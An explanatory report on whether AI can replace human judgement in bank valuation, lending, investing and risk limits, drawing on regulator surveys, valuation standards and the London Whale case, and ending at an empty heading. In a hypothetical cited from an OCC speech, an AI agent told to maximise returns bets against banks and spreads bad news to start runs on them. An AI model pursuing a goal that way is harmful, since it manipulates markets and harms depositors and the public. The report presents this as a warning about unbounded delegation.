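# Whether human judgement can be removed from bank valuation, lending, investment and risk decisions

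## The decisions at issue and what removing human judgement would mean

Banks lend money that may not be repaid, hold assets whose price may fall, and set aside part of their earnings against expected losses. Statistical models have helped bankers with this work for decades. A credit score, for example, uses a borrower's payment history to estimate how likely that person is to repay. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends this practice. Some newer systems find patterns in data that no analyst specified, generative AI writes text and code on request, and an AI agent carries out several steps and acts with little human direction. Banks and their supervisors therefore have to decide whether AI should assist the people who make financial decisions or replace them. AI assists a person who uses its output to make a decision, and replaces that person if its output takes effect without anyone deciding.

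"Judgement" here means a choice a person makes that the data and the model do not settle, such as what to assume, how to weigh goals or when to make an exception to a rule.

### Four kinds of decision

A bank that has lent $90 million against an office tower may need to value the building when no similar tower has sold recently. An appraiser can divide the building's yearly net income by the return that a buyer would demand. If the income were $6 million, a buyer who wanted 6% a year would pay $100 million, while one who wanted 7.5% would pay $80 million. The choice of rate therefore decides whether the building's value covers the debt. Office loans are a current concern for American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, noted in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had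 written off more office debt as lost.

*AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, a speech Michael Hsu (2024) gave as the OCC's acting head, describes a real case involving loan approval. A bank's staff used an AI algorithm to review applicants the bank had refused a credit card, and concluded that the bank could safely have lent to a significant portion of them. However, the staff could not easily explain the algorithm's decisions, and an applicant it turned down would want to know why.

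Investing means deciding what to own and then carrying out the trade. A fund manager considering a retailer's bonds must assess the company, how long the client can wait and how large a loss the client would tolerate. Machines took over the trading well before they took over the choice of what to own. In Hsu's account, traders once worked by phone, with computers supplying prices and forecasts. Later the computers guided the traders' actions, and eventually algorithms bought and sold by themselves under instructions that people had written in advance.

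The last kind of decision sets how much loss a bank prepares for or permits. A loss provision is money that a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Suppose a bank holds $2 billion of loans. In an ordinary year, 3% of them default and the bank loses 40% of each, or $24 million in total. In a recession, 8% default and it loses half of each, or $80 million in total. If the bank gives the recession a weight of 20%, it sets aside about $35 million; at 40%, it sets aside about $46 million. Past recessions can help the bank choose that weight, but they don't determine it. Risk limits also require a choice. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, for example 1%. A model can estimate a trading desk's VaR at $18 million, but somebody still has to decide whether the limit should be $20 million, which would allow that risk, or $10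 million, which would not.

The stakes of these decisions depend on their size, whether they can be undone, and who bears the loss. The four kinds of decision differ considerably in these respects. A manager can usually sell a widely traded bond the next morning, at some cost, but a bank cannot call in a mortgage just because it has changed its mind. A bank can revise a provision the next quarter, but by then it may have paid dividends out of profits it never made. Wrongly refusing a credit card costs the bank a little income and may cost the applicant much more. If the bank fails, the losses can reach depositors and taxpayers who had no say in its decisions.

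Size is the easiest of these to misjudge, because a bank applies an automated rule many times. A $5,000 limit on one card is a small decision, but the same cut-off applied to 200,000 applicants governs $1 billion of credit (these figures are again illustrative). The Bank of England's 2024 survey of AI in finance accounted for this in its notion of "materiality". According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, most models served low-materiality functions, where the effect is small because, for example, it reaches few customers.

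### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish between prediction and judgement, both of which are part of a loan decision. Prediction fills in missing information, such as how likely the borrower is to default. Judgement puts a value on the possible results. The lender must weigh how bad a default would be against how bad it would be to lose a good customer, and so decide how much risk is worth taking.

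A little arithmetic shows where each enters. Call the chance of default *p*, the bank's gain from a loan that the borrower repays *G*, and its loss from one that goes bad *L*. Lending pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With an illustrative gain (*G*) of $800 and loss (*L*) of $6,000, the cut-off is 800 / 6,800, or about 11.8%. An applicant with a 9% chance of default falls below it, and the bank can expect to earn $188 from such a loan. A better model would estimate the 9% more accurately, but it would not help set the cut-off, which depends on what the bank counts as a gain or a loss. The bank must decide, for example, whether *L* includes the harm to a family that falls behind on its payments, and whether *G* includes the business that a young customer may bring in ten years' time. A cautious board may also set the cut-off at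 6% because it fears that loans of this type would all default together in a slump, and records of individual repayments cannot settle how cautious it should be.

The line between forecast and judgement is less clear in practice than in the formula. Whoever builds the model decides which years of data to use and whether the next recession will resemble the last one, so the 9% also depends partly on judgement. A developer can also train a model on loan officers' past decisions to predict the cut-off they would have chosen. This automates the use of their judgement, but doesn't show that it was right or that it suits a different economy. The distinction still matters because forecasting defaults better than people do doesn't by itself qualify a machine to decide who gets the loans. Greater accuracy is a strong reason to hand over the forecast, but handing over the decision is justified only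 if someone has already valued the outcomes well enough for the case at hand.

### Three meanings of "removal"

Removing human judgement can mean that nobody approves each case. Much of trading has long worked this way, since no trader confirms every order that an algorithm sends. Vendors would like lending to do the same. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the AI company Taktile, argued in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) that a small business could get an answer on a loan within five minutes instead of fourteen days. He has a product to sell, and he gave no figures on how many of the faster loans go bad. Some regulators also accept that a person need not approve every case. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission wants controls in proportion to a system's authority and possible impact, and does not ask for human approval of every output,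 according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*.

**Nobody sets the assumptions, thresholds and limits.** In the loan example, the machine would determine the 11.8% as well as the 9%. Hsu gave a thought experiment about where this could lead, in which programmers tell an AI agent to maximise stock returns. The agent works out from market history that the worst crashes go with bank runs, that bank runs go with bad news, and that viral posts spread bad news cheaply. So it bets against a group of banks and then spreads information to start runs on them. Hsu found the story "uncomfortably plausible". The agent could do this even if all its forecasts were accurate, because nobody limited how it could pursue its goal.

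The regulators and firms in this debate do not ask for that kind of removal. The Hong Kong commission expects firms to give a system clear objectives, define which data it may access and which actions it may take, and keep a way to intervene. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which records meetings with banks and insurers, reports that several participants wanted to put more effort into testing, monitoring and guardrails (limits set by people) around outcomes. Banks already use a similar arrangement when they let human traders decide individual trades within a set limit. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November 2026 speech that delegation has long carried the risk that an agent's aims will differ from those of the person it acts for, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

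A bank could still give up its thresholds without meaning to, by buying a model and leaving the supplier's settings as they are.

Removing human judgement could mean that **nobody answers for the outcome**. Air Canada has come closest to arguing for this. Jake Moffat asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it encouraged him to book at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow such refunds. When Moffat sued, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told him. Hsu says the company treated the chatbot as something like a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal ruled for Moffat.

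British regulators have since ruled out the same argument in finance. In October 2026, four of them, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms, stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, as Legal 500 notes. Their statement concerned personal agents that act for consumers. More generally, the FCA holds regulated firms and their senior managers responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

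So no one proposes to abolish accountability, but an executive can be fully answerable in law for a system that nobody at the firm understands. Hsu thought Air Canada's reasoning deserved a second look from a manager's point of view. When an employee gives wrong advice, the company can find out who was at fault and prevent a repeat, but with an opaque chatbot that runs on a supplier's model, it may not know whom to hold to account or what to fix. Later survey figures partly support him. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of British financial firms relied on deep technical understanding for the AI systems they had developed themselves, and only 24% for those they got from outside. Hsu proposed dividing responsibility between the firm and its AI supplier, much as cloud-computing companies and their customers already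 divide the work of security.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe how closely a person is involved in each decision. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the system decides by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out* of the loop, the system decides and acts with nobody watching, though people may have set its limits beforehand and may study its results later. Only the first arrangement counts as assistance here, and only if the approver really decides. Someone who approves nearly everything the machine proposes with little scrutiny is only nominally in the loop. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to check a machine's output less than it deserves.

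Hsu described the same thing as a sequence of three stages. AI is first an *input*, which supplies information for a person to consider, then a *co-pilot*, which helps people do more, faster, and then an *agent*, which executes decisions on people's behalf. He took the pattern from the history of electronic trading, and warned that the damage from weak controls rises steeply from one stage to the next. He advised banks to stop before each new stage until they have the right controls in place and know who is accountable. He argued that firms under competitive pressure find it very hard to tell at the time that growth has outrun control, so they should set these stopping points in advance.

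Agents put the most strain on human approval. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) appears to go further. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon quotes the global survey as finding "traditional manual oversight" a poor fit for the technology. But the same summary includes a warning that errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated. If people cannot keep up with a system, that is also, on its face, a reason to run it more slowly.

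### How far banks have gone

In the United States, the OCC reported in spring 2026 that banks generally confined generative and agentic AI to specific uses, with guardrails and human-in-the-loop accountability. The uses it had seen were mainly for productivity and customer experience, but it added that banks "may consider expanding their use" of both for material financial decisions. These findings cover newer kinds of AI. Banks have used older kinds for many years, and a count of agents would not include a scoring model that approves a credit card by itself.

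The most detailed recent figures are British. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The firms gave their agents very different amounts of freedom:

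| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Headlines have focused on the last row, which represents about two firms. The 46% deserves as much attention, because an agent that acts within rules may already be replacing a person in the strict sense that its output can take effect without anyone deciding. But this mostly happens where little is at stake. Agents for office productivity and writing code were the most common types, and no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the coming year.

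The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also produced a figure of 2%, but the two figures measure different things and so do not show two years of standstill. The 2024 figure was the share of AI *uses* with fully autonomous decision-making, while 55% of uses had some degree of automated decision-making. The 2026 figure is the share of *firms* with broadly autonomous agents. A share of firms is also a poor measure of volume, since, according to Lewis Silkin, ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 62% of the highly material ones. The respondents do not represent the whole sector.

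Other counts vary widely. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with the 2% figure unless the report counts acting within set rules as autonomy, which it may well do. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their licensed affiliates and found 30% of firms using agentic AI, while Zhou, in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, gives 13% from a research institute's survey. The trend is clearer than the current level of use, and the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI's future in retail finance, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

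JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese news service 凤凰网财经 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These firms leave the decision about what to buy to people. This is compatible with decades of algorithmic trading, because an algorithm that splits a large order into small ones carries out a decision that a person has made.

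### Three positions

One camp would replace people wherever the machine is more accurate, and sees each human approval as slowing decisions and making them less consistent. The credit-card case makes this view appealing, since the bank's standard method had turned away people who could probably have repaid. A second camp would let AI assist but never decide, as the four investment firms do with trades. A third would let the machine decide where errors are small, visible and easy to reverse, and would keep a person involved in all other cases. The Hong Kong commission's rule of proportion and Hsu's gates both fit this third view.

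Each position rests on a claim that evidence can test. Replacing people wherever the machine is more accurate assumes that a bank can measure accuracy before losses occur, which is harder for a ten-year loan than for a one-day trade. The assist-only view holds up only if people correct the machine's mistakes more often than they change its correct answers to wrong ones. Deciding by type of case requires a bank to know in advance which cases are dangerous.

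## How a valuation is made and where judgement enters

Most of a bank's other decisions start from a valuation. A lender needs to know what a house or an office tower is worth before deciding how much to lend against it, and a trading desk cannot measure its losses until it has priced what it holds. Accounts often use *fair value*, the price at which the owner could sell the asset in an orderly transaction on the valuation date. Anyone can look up that price for a listed share, but a toll road may be sold once in twenty years, and between sales somebody has to estimate what a buyer would pay.

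### From method to sign-off

An analyst valuing a toll-road company begins by choosing a method. The *market approach* starts from the prices of similar companies. The *income approach* forecasts the cash the road will bring in and converts it into a single value today. This choice is largely a matter of convention. The FCA's *Private market valuation practices* (2025) covers 36 firms with around £3 trillion of private assets, which rarely trade. The firms relied mainly on the income approach for stakes in infrastructure and on the market approach for young companies. But some private-equity managers avoided cash-flow forecasts because they thought these required too much judgement, while others preferred them because they set out the assumptions more specifically.

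The analyst then gathers the inputs, such as traffic counts, toll rates and repair costs. The International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), a non-profit body, writes global standards for this work. Under its *International Valuation Standards* (2024), data should be accurate, complete, timely and traceable to their origin, but valuers may use data that fall short if they conclude that the data are still relevant. Even accurate traffic counts from 2020 may be a poor guide to a normal year.

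Analysts use assumptions to fill gaps in the data. Suppose that listed road operators sell for ten times their yearly earnings, and that the company earns $150 million a year. At the same multiple, it would be worth $1.5 billion. But it is smaller than the listed operators and its owners could not sell their shares quickly, so the analyst takes off 20% and arrives at $1.2 billion. The FCA often saw firms significantly change how they applied such discounts, even though they mostly kept to the same comparison companies.

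The calculation that follows is mechanical, and people add little to it and can make mistakes. Some firms told the FCA that they had introduced automated valuation software to make their work more consistent and reduce human error. AI agents now attempt to build the whole spreadsheet.

Someone independent of the analyst should then check the result, and a committee usually signs it off. More than 90% of the valuation processes in the FCA's questionnaire had a valuation committee. But in some cases the minutes did not record how the committee had reached its decisions, and members could not describe an example when asked, so the FCA could not be confident that anyone had exercised effective oversight.

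### The three levels of fair value

IFRS 13, the international accounting standard on fair value, ranks the inputs to a valuation by how directly they come from a market. The definitions in the table follow *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement*, a guide from ICAEW, an English accountancy institute. The examples are illustrative.

| Level | Inputs | Example | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
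| 1 | Unadjusted quoted prices for the identical asset in an active market | A listed share | Very little |
| 2 | Other observable inputs, such as quoted prices for similar assets | A bond that seldom trades, priced from similar companies' bonds | Which bonds are similar, and how far to adjust for differences |
| 3 | Unobservable inputs, where there is little or no market activity | A stake in a private toll road | Growth, the discount rate and the risks particular to this road |

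Many valuations mix inputs from different levels. Each takes the level of the lowest-level input that is significant to the whole measurement, as IAS Plus' *IFRS 13 — Fair Value Measurement* explains. For example, a derivative's price might depend on nine observable interest rates and one unobservable estimate of how two markets move together. If that estimate significantly affects the price, the entire derivative belongs in Level 3. Deciding what counts as significant also takes judgement.

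An asset's level in the fair value hierarchy can change even when the asset has not. If buyers disappear, last month's quoted price may no longer be much use. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement Illustrative Examples* include one on estimating a market rate of return after trading has fallen sharply. The valuation therefore depends more on judgement just when a lender may most need to know what its collateral would sell for.

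Even at Level 3, IFRS 13 requires the assumptions that market participants would use, so an analyst who dislikes toll roads is not allowed to value one lower for that reason. The cut-off for a loan, by contrast, depends on what the lender wants. Fair value is closer to a forecast of what other people would pay, which a machine could in principle learn to make. But a model needs past sales to learn from, and Level 3 assets have few.

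### One percentage point

The income approach shows how much can depend on a single assumption. Suppose an asset will produce cash of *C* next year, the cash will grow at a steady rate *g* for ever, and a buyer would demand a yearly return of *r*, known as the discount rate. Each future payment is worth less the longer the buyer waits for it. Adding up all the discounted payments gives

value = *C* / (1 + *r*) + *C*(1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*)² + *C*(1 + *g*)² / (1 + *r*)³ + …, which simplifies, when *r* is greater than *g*, to value = *C* / (*r* − *g*).

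An asset that generates 100 million in cash next year, growing at 2% a year, is worth 1,667 million at a discount rate of 8% (100 / 0.06). It is worth 2,000 million at 7% and 1,429 million at 9%. The table also shows values at other growth rates (all figures are illustrations, in millions).

| Discount rate | Growth of 1% | Growth of 2% | Growth of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,667 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
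| 8% | 1,429 | 1,667 | 2,000 |
| 9% | 1,250 | 1,429 | 1,667 |

Data can settle part of the choice between 7% and 9%. Government bond yields show what investors earn for waiting without much risk, say 4%. Share prices and past returns help estimate the extra return that investors demand from this type of business, but the estimate might be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, depending on which years the analyst studies. The analyst must then add something for the risks of this particular asset, perhaps as little as 0.5% or as much as 1.5%. The low figures add up to 7% and the high ones to 9%. The FCA found that firms used significant judgement over this last component, which they often set when they bought the asset and adjusted later.

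A recent sale would narrow the range. If a similar company with expected cash of 50 million and the same growth had just sold for 800 million, its buyer would have accepted a discount rate of 8.25%. At that rate, the first asset would be worth 1,600 million. The analyst still has to decide whether the two companies are alike, but other people can examine that decision more easily than a choice of 8% made without a comparable sale.

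Waiting for the results tests only part of a valuation. At a discount rate of 8%, about 56% of the asset's value comes from cash that arrives after the first ten years, so a bank that tracked the forecast for a decade would have tested less than half of the value. Firms can instead *backtest*, comparing an asset's sale price with their last valuation of it. Most of the firms that the FCA examined closely did this and found it valuable. But a sale tests the valuation of one asset on one date, and firms that hold private loans until repayment seldom have a sale price to compare.

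### Checking the price and deducting for doubt

Banks check the values that traders put on their own positions. In *independent price verification*, staff who do not trade compare these values, called marks, with outside evidence such as recent deals and dealers' quotes. Suppose a trader marks a bond at 97% of its face value while three dealers offer about 94%. On a holding with a face value of $200 million, the gap is $6 million, and the trader must justify it or accept a lower mark. Software can make thousands of these comparisons overnight. At Level 3 there may be no outside price, so the staff must examine the assumptions behind the mark instead.

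EU rules add a further step called prudent valuation. Fair value is a single figure even where the evidence supports a range, so a bank must estimate how much lower a cautious value would be and deduct the difference from its regulatory capital, which exists to absorb losses. If the bank in the earlier example reported 1,667 million but considered 1,429 million prudent, it would deduct 238 million from that capital and leave the figure in its accounts unchanged. A model can help to estimate the range, but deciding how cautious to be means judging how serious an error would be, and the authorities make much of that decision for the banks.

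### How judgement distorts a value

People who choose the assumptions in a valuation can choose ones that suit them. In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), inadequate valuation practices let traders hide substantial losses for months.

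The traders valued the portfolio themselves at the end of each day, and the bank used their valuations to calculate profit and loss, according to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. At the end of 2011 the portfolio contained $217 billion of positions on one side of the market and $166 billion on the other. Adjusting every price by 0.1% in the desk's favour would improve the reported result by about $380 million.

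JPMorgan later admitted, in a settlement with the SEC, the US securities regulator, that subjective valuation techniques had made it easier for the traders to mismark the portfolio. Spreadsheet miscalculations had also caused large valuation errors. By late April 2012, senior managers knew that the bank's investment banking unit used far more conservative prices for the same kind of derivatives, which would have added about $750 million to the losses. In July the bank restated its first-quarter results, lowering its pre-tax income by $660 million.

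JPMorgan had a valuation control group for this office, but the SEC called the group ineffective in an order and gave this as part of the reason the bank failed to detect the full losses. The case supports automation up to a point, because these positions, unlike toll roads, had a market. According to a later SEC complaint, the bank eventually went back to marking the portfolio at mid-market prices, halfway between what dealers would pay and what they would charge. A program could have applied that rule every evening and compared the results with the investment bank's prices. But an automatic calculation can still be wrong, as the faulty spreadsheets showed, and somebody with enough standing would still have had to act on the warning.

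House appraisers face a milder pressure. An appraiser working for a mortgage lender often knows the price the buyer and seller have agreed, and a lower appraisal can stop the sale. Housing economists have long reported that appraisals tend to cluster at the agreed price or just above it. A negotiated price is good evidence of value, so the clustering does not prove that the appraisals are wrong. But appraisals that nearly always confirm the agreed price give the lender little protection when a buyer overpays.

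The FCA's review found conflicts of interest in private markets too. Some managers charge fees based on the fund's value, so they earn more when the valuation is higher. Others use unrealised gains to attract investors to their next fund. Firms had generally identified the conflicts over fees and pay, but had only partly identified and documented the others.

One of these conflicts directly affects lenders. Most firms in the questionnaire had borrowed in some form against a fund's assets, and such loans commonly limit the debt to a share of the assets' value. For example, a £60 million loan with a 35% limit is in breach if the assets fall from £200 million to £160 million, because the debt is then 37.5% of their value. If the manager values the assets at £175 million instead, the reported ratio is 34% and the lender does not learn of the breach. Most firms the FCA asked said they borrowed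 too little for this to tempt them.

Distortion can also lower values or smooth them over time. The FCA saw some conservative adjustments that made values steadier or left room for a gain on sale. In a few cases, firms changed the discount rate in ways that dampened the effect of public market movements. In the earlier example, a rise in the rate from 8% to 9% would lower the value by 14%. If the manager decided that the asset itself had meanwhile become less risky, and took 0.7 percentage points off the rate, the reported fall would be only 5%. The firms gave reasons for their adjustments, such as differences between the asset and its listed peers, and some of those reasons may have been sound. The regulator did not test whether any particular valuation was right, so its review is evidence of incentives and weak records, but not of the size of the errors.

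People can also distort a value by not updating it. Most of the firms the FCA examined closely did not revalue their assets outside the normal cycle when the COVID-19 pandemic began or when Russia invaded Ukraine. Only a minority of the firms in the questionnaire had set thresholds for triggering such a revaluation. A program could easily monitor a threshold once someone had chosen it.

### Automated valuation models

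Homes are much easier to value by machine than toll roads because so many homes are sold. An *automated valuation model* (AVM) uses records of past sales to estimate how prices vary with features such as location, floor area and age, then applies those patterns to the home being valued. If similar flats nearby have sold for $4,000 per square metre, a flat of 90 square metres has a starting value of $360,000. The model might add 3% because prices have risen since those sales and take off 5% because the flat has no lift, which gives about $352,000.

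Such a model costs little to run and doesn't need the agreed price as an input, so its valuation can be free of the pressure that an appraiser faces. Unless somebody has recorded damp, a cracked wall or a new kitchen, the model will treat the home as typical of its kind. It has the least relevant data where few homes sell or where each one is unusual. Even a model with a small average error can lose money for an owner who relies on it in a market it doesn't suit, as happened to the property company Zillow when it bought homes using its own price forecasts.

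Bias can return through the choice of model. A lender that wants to approve a loan could run three AVMs and use the highest estimate. The valuation would then be too high even though no appraiser had yielded to pressure.

### What the standards reserve for a valuer

Under the IVSC's standards, no "model without the valuer applying professional judgement", such as an AVM, can produce a compliant valuation. This appears to settle the matter for professional valuations, but it does so partly by definition, because the IVSC defines an AVM as a model that runs without a valuer assessing and selecting the inputs or reviewing the outputs. If a valuer does that work, the same software becomes a tool in a valuation that can comply. *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft Red Line* (2026), a draft of the next edition, keeps the definition.

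The IVSC uses "professional judgement" to mean using knowledge, experience and critical reasoning to make an informed decision. This covers more than choices the data leave open, and it includes skills that a machine might acquire. The standards also require the valuer to understand how the model operates, which could rule out some opaque AI systems even with a valuer present. IVSC's *Navigating the Rise of AI in Valuation* concludes that AI can support valuers but cannot replace them. The IVSC exists to advance the valuation profession, so it might be expected to take this view, and the conclusion does not rest on a comparison of valuers' errors with those of machines.

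The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) takes the same position on compliance. AVM output does not comply with its valuation rules, known as the Red Book, unless a valuer has applied professional judgement to it (RICS, *AI or Automated Valuation Model*, 2025). A separate RICS standard on AI has applied to its members worldwide since 9 March 2026. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) requires surveyors to make a written record before relying on an AI output that materially affects the service. The record must cover the assumptions, any concerns about reliability and the reasons for them, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for using the output.

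The standard makes an exception for automated or high-volume work. Pullinger and Rowlands consider it generally unnecessary and disproportionate to examine every output of such work. Firms must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output, including those nobody has checked. Read together, this exception and the Red Book let a firm automate a large batch of estimates, but not present an unreviewed AVM figure as a compliant valuation.

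IVSC standards apply only where a law, a professional body or a contract requires them, and a lender may not need a compliant valuation. In the United States, six federal agencies adopted a rule on AVMs that took effect on 1 October 2025, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The rule covers models that mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value a borrower's main home, as Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains.

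These firms must have controls designed to ensure high confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, and seek to avoid conflicts of interest. They must also test and review random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law, according to Compliance Alliance's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, which reproduces the rule's summary. None of these five standards requires a person to approve each valuation.

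Random sampling is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose a lender uses a model to value 10,000 homes and a reviewer checks 200 of them at random. If a fault affects 5% of the homes, the sample will almost certainly include some of them, typically about ten. If the model has badly overvalued just five unusual houses, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

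## How lending decisions are divided between models and people

A valuation tells a lender roughly what it could recover if a borrower stopped paying. The lender also has to estimate how likely that is and how much the borrower would owe by then. Banks combine these estimates in a standard formula:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

*Exposure* is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default, and *loss given default* is the share of that amount the bank never gets back. For example, if a loan has an exposure of 100, a 10% chance of default and a loss given default of 45%, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.45 × 100, or 4.5.

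All three inputs involve some judgement. Banks commonly treat a borrower who is 90 days late as being in default, but people chose that threshold. A company that has drawn 40 of a credit line of 100 may draw most of the rest as it gets into trouble, so the bank has to forecast its exposure. Loss given default depends on what the collateral will sell for. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a bank whose three estimates are each 20% too low expects only about half of its true loss. Banks use the result to price loans and to set provisions. People may also adjust the total provisions for a whole portfolio with an overlay.

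### From application to approval

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how American lenders decide on car loans. The car dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders at once. A lender gets a credit bureau report, which usually includes a general credit score, and calculates its own score. A program then compares the scores, the buyer's debts and income, and the car's age and mileage with the lender's cut-offs. It approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst.

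Applications go to an analyst if they fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if something in them is missing or doesn't match, such as an address that belongs to a different social security number. The analyst does not see all the factors behind the program's result and reassesses the application using the lender's guidelines. For example, a bankruptcy can lower a credit score for seven to ten years, but an analyst may conclude that the applicant has long since recovered. The analyst can also approve the loan on conditions, such as a larger down payment or a cheaper car.

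In this arrangement the program replaces people in the clear cases, and in the others it mostly determines which applications a person reviews. Lenders differ widely in how many cases they count as clear. In Khoei's data on loans that lenders had packaged and sold to investors, Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automated decisions, Nissan's finance company still underwrote more than half of its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters. These shares hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. Machines have therefore already replaced the person who approves the loan in a large part of American car lending.

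### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a loan of 100 earns the bank 4 if the borrower repays and costs it 45 if the borrower defaults. By the break-even rule from the credit example earlier, the loan pays only if the chance of default is below 4 / (4 + 45), or about 8.2%. (Setting the expected loss equal to the 4 would give 8.9%, which is too high because a borrower who defaults does not pay the 4.)

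The model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 10%. On average the bank would earn 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from repayment and lose 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 from default, so it should refuse. A loan officer who wants to approve the loan needs a reason to change one of these numbers. A guarantor might reduce the loss on default to below 36, or the bank could charge enough to earn more than 5 on repayment, although a higher interest rate also makes the loan harder to repay. More often the officer believes this applicant's chance of default is lower than 10%.

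Suppose the officer knows that the applicant, who runs a cleaning firm, has just signed a three-year contract with a hospital. The table uses illustrative figures to show what would have to be true of 1,000 applicants with the same 10% score for that fact to matter.

| | Default | Repay | Total | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a contract of this kind | 45 | 540 | 585 | 7.7% |
| Has no such contract | 55 | 360 | 415 | 13.3% |
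| All applicants scored at 10% | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Here the contract brings the default rate just below the cut-off, because 60% of the applicants who repay have one, compared with 45% of those who default. To get below the cut-off, the odds of default have to fall from 1 to 9 to less than 4 to 45, which requires a fact that is less than 80% as common among defaulters as among people who repay. "He seemed honest" may not be such a fact, because plenty of people who default seem honest too.

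The fact also has to be missing from the model's data. If the hospital's payments already appear in the bank statements the model used, the officer is counting the same evidence twice.

A bank cannot easily tell afterwards whether an officer's overrides were sound. Out of 100 overridden loans, about eight would default if the officer was right and ten if the model was right, but chance can easily move the count by three. The bank has to pool a thousand or more overrides to see the difference. It can do this only if officers record each override and the reasons for it, as EU capital rules require of banks that use their own rating models.

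### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical ones, on questions such as which students would succeed or which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas usually did at least as well. Later reviews of many more studies reached much the same conclusion, though experts did better in a minority of them. A formula gives the same result for the same information every time, and it doesn't put extra weight on a detail because it is vivid. An expert who seldom learns how cases turned out also has little chance to improve.

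In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that scoring raised profits by about $1,000 a loan. Roughly half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the other half from offering larger or easier loans to safer ones. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, adds that scoring narrowed the gaps in profitability between dealerships, which suggests that it partly made up for poor local knowledge at the weaker ones.

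A 2022 study by Liu found that a machine-learning model also outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the officers used fewer of the recorded facts than the model did and relied on the most noticeable ones.

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but when one occurs it decides the outcome. In lending, the equivalent might be that an applicant's only customer closed down yesterday, or that the arrears on a credit report belong to someone else with the same name.

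The broken-leg exception is an argument for keeping a person who can intervene, but it applies to few cases. The hospital contract in the example does not qualify, because it moved the estimate by only a little over two percentage points. Someone who treats every such detail as decisive will often overrule the formula and gradually lose the consistency that made it better. The value of overrides therefore depends on how well people can tell decisive facts from merely interesting ones, which a lender can find out only by experiment.

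### A machine against human underwriters

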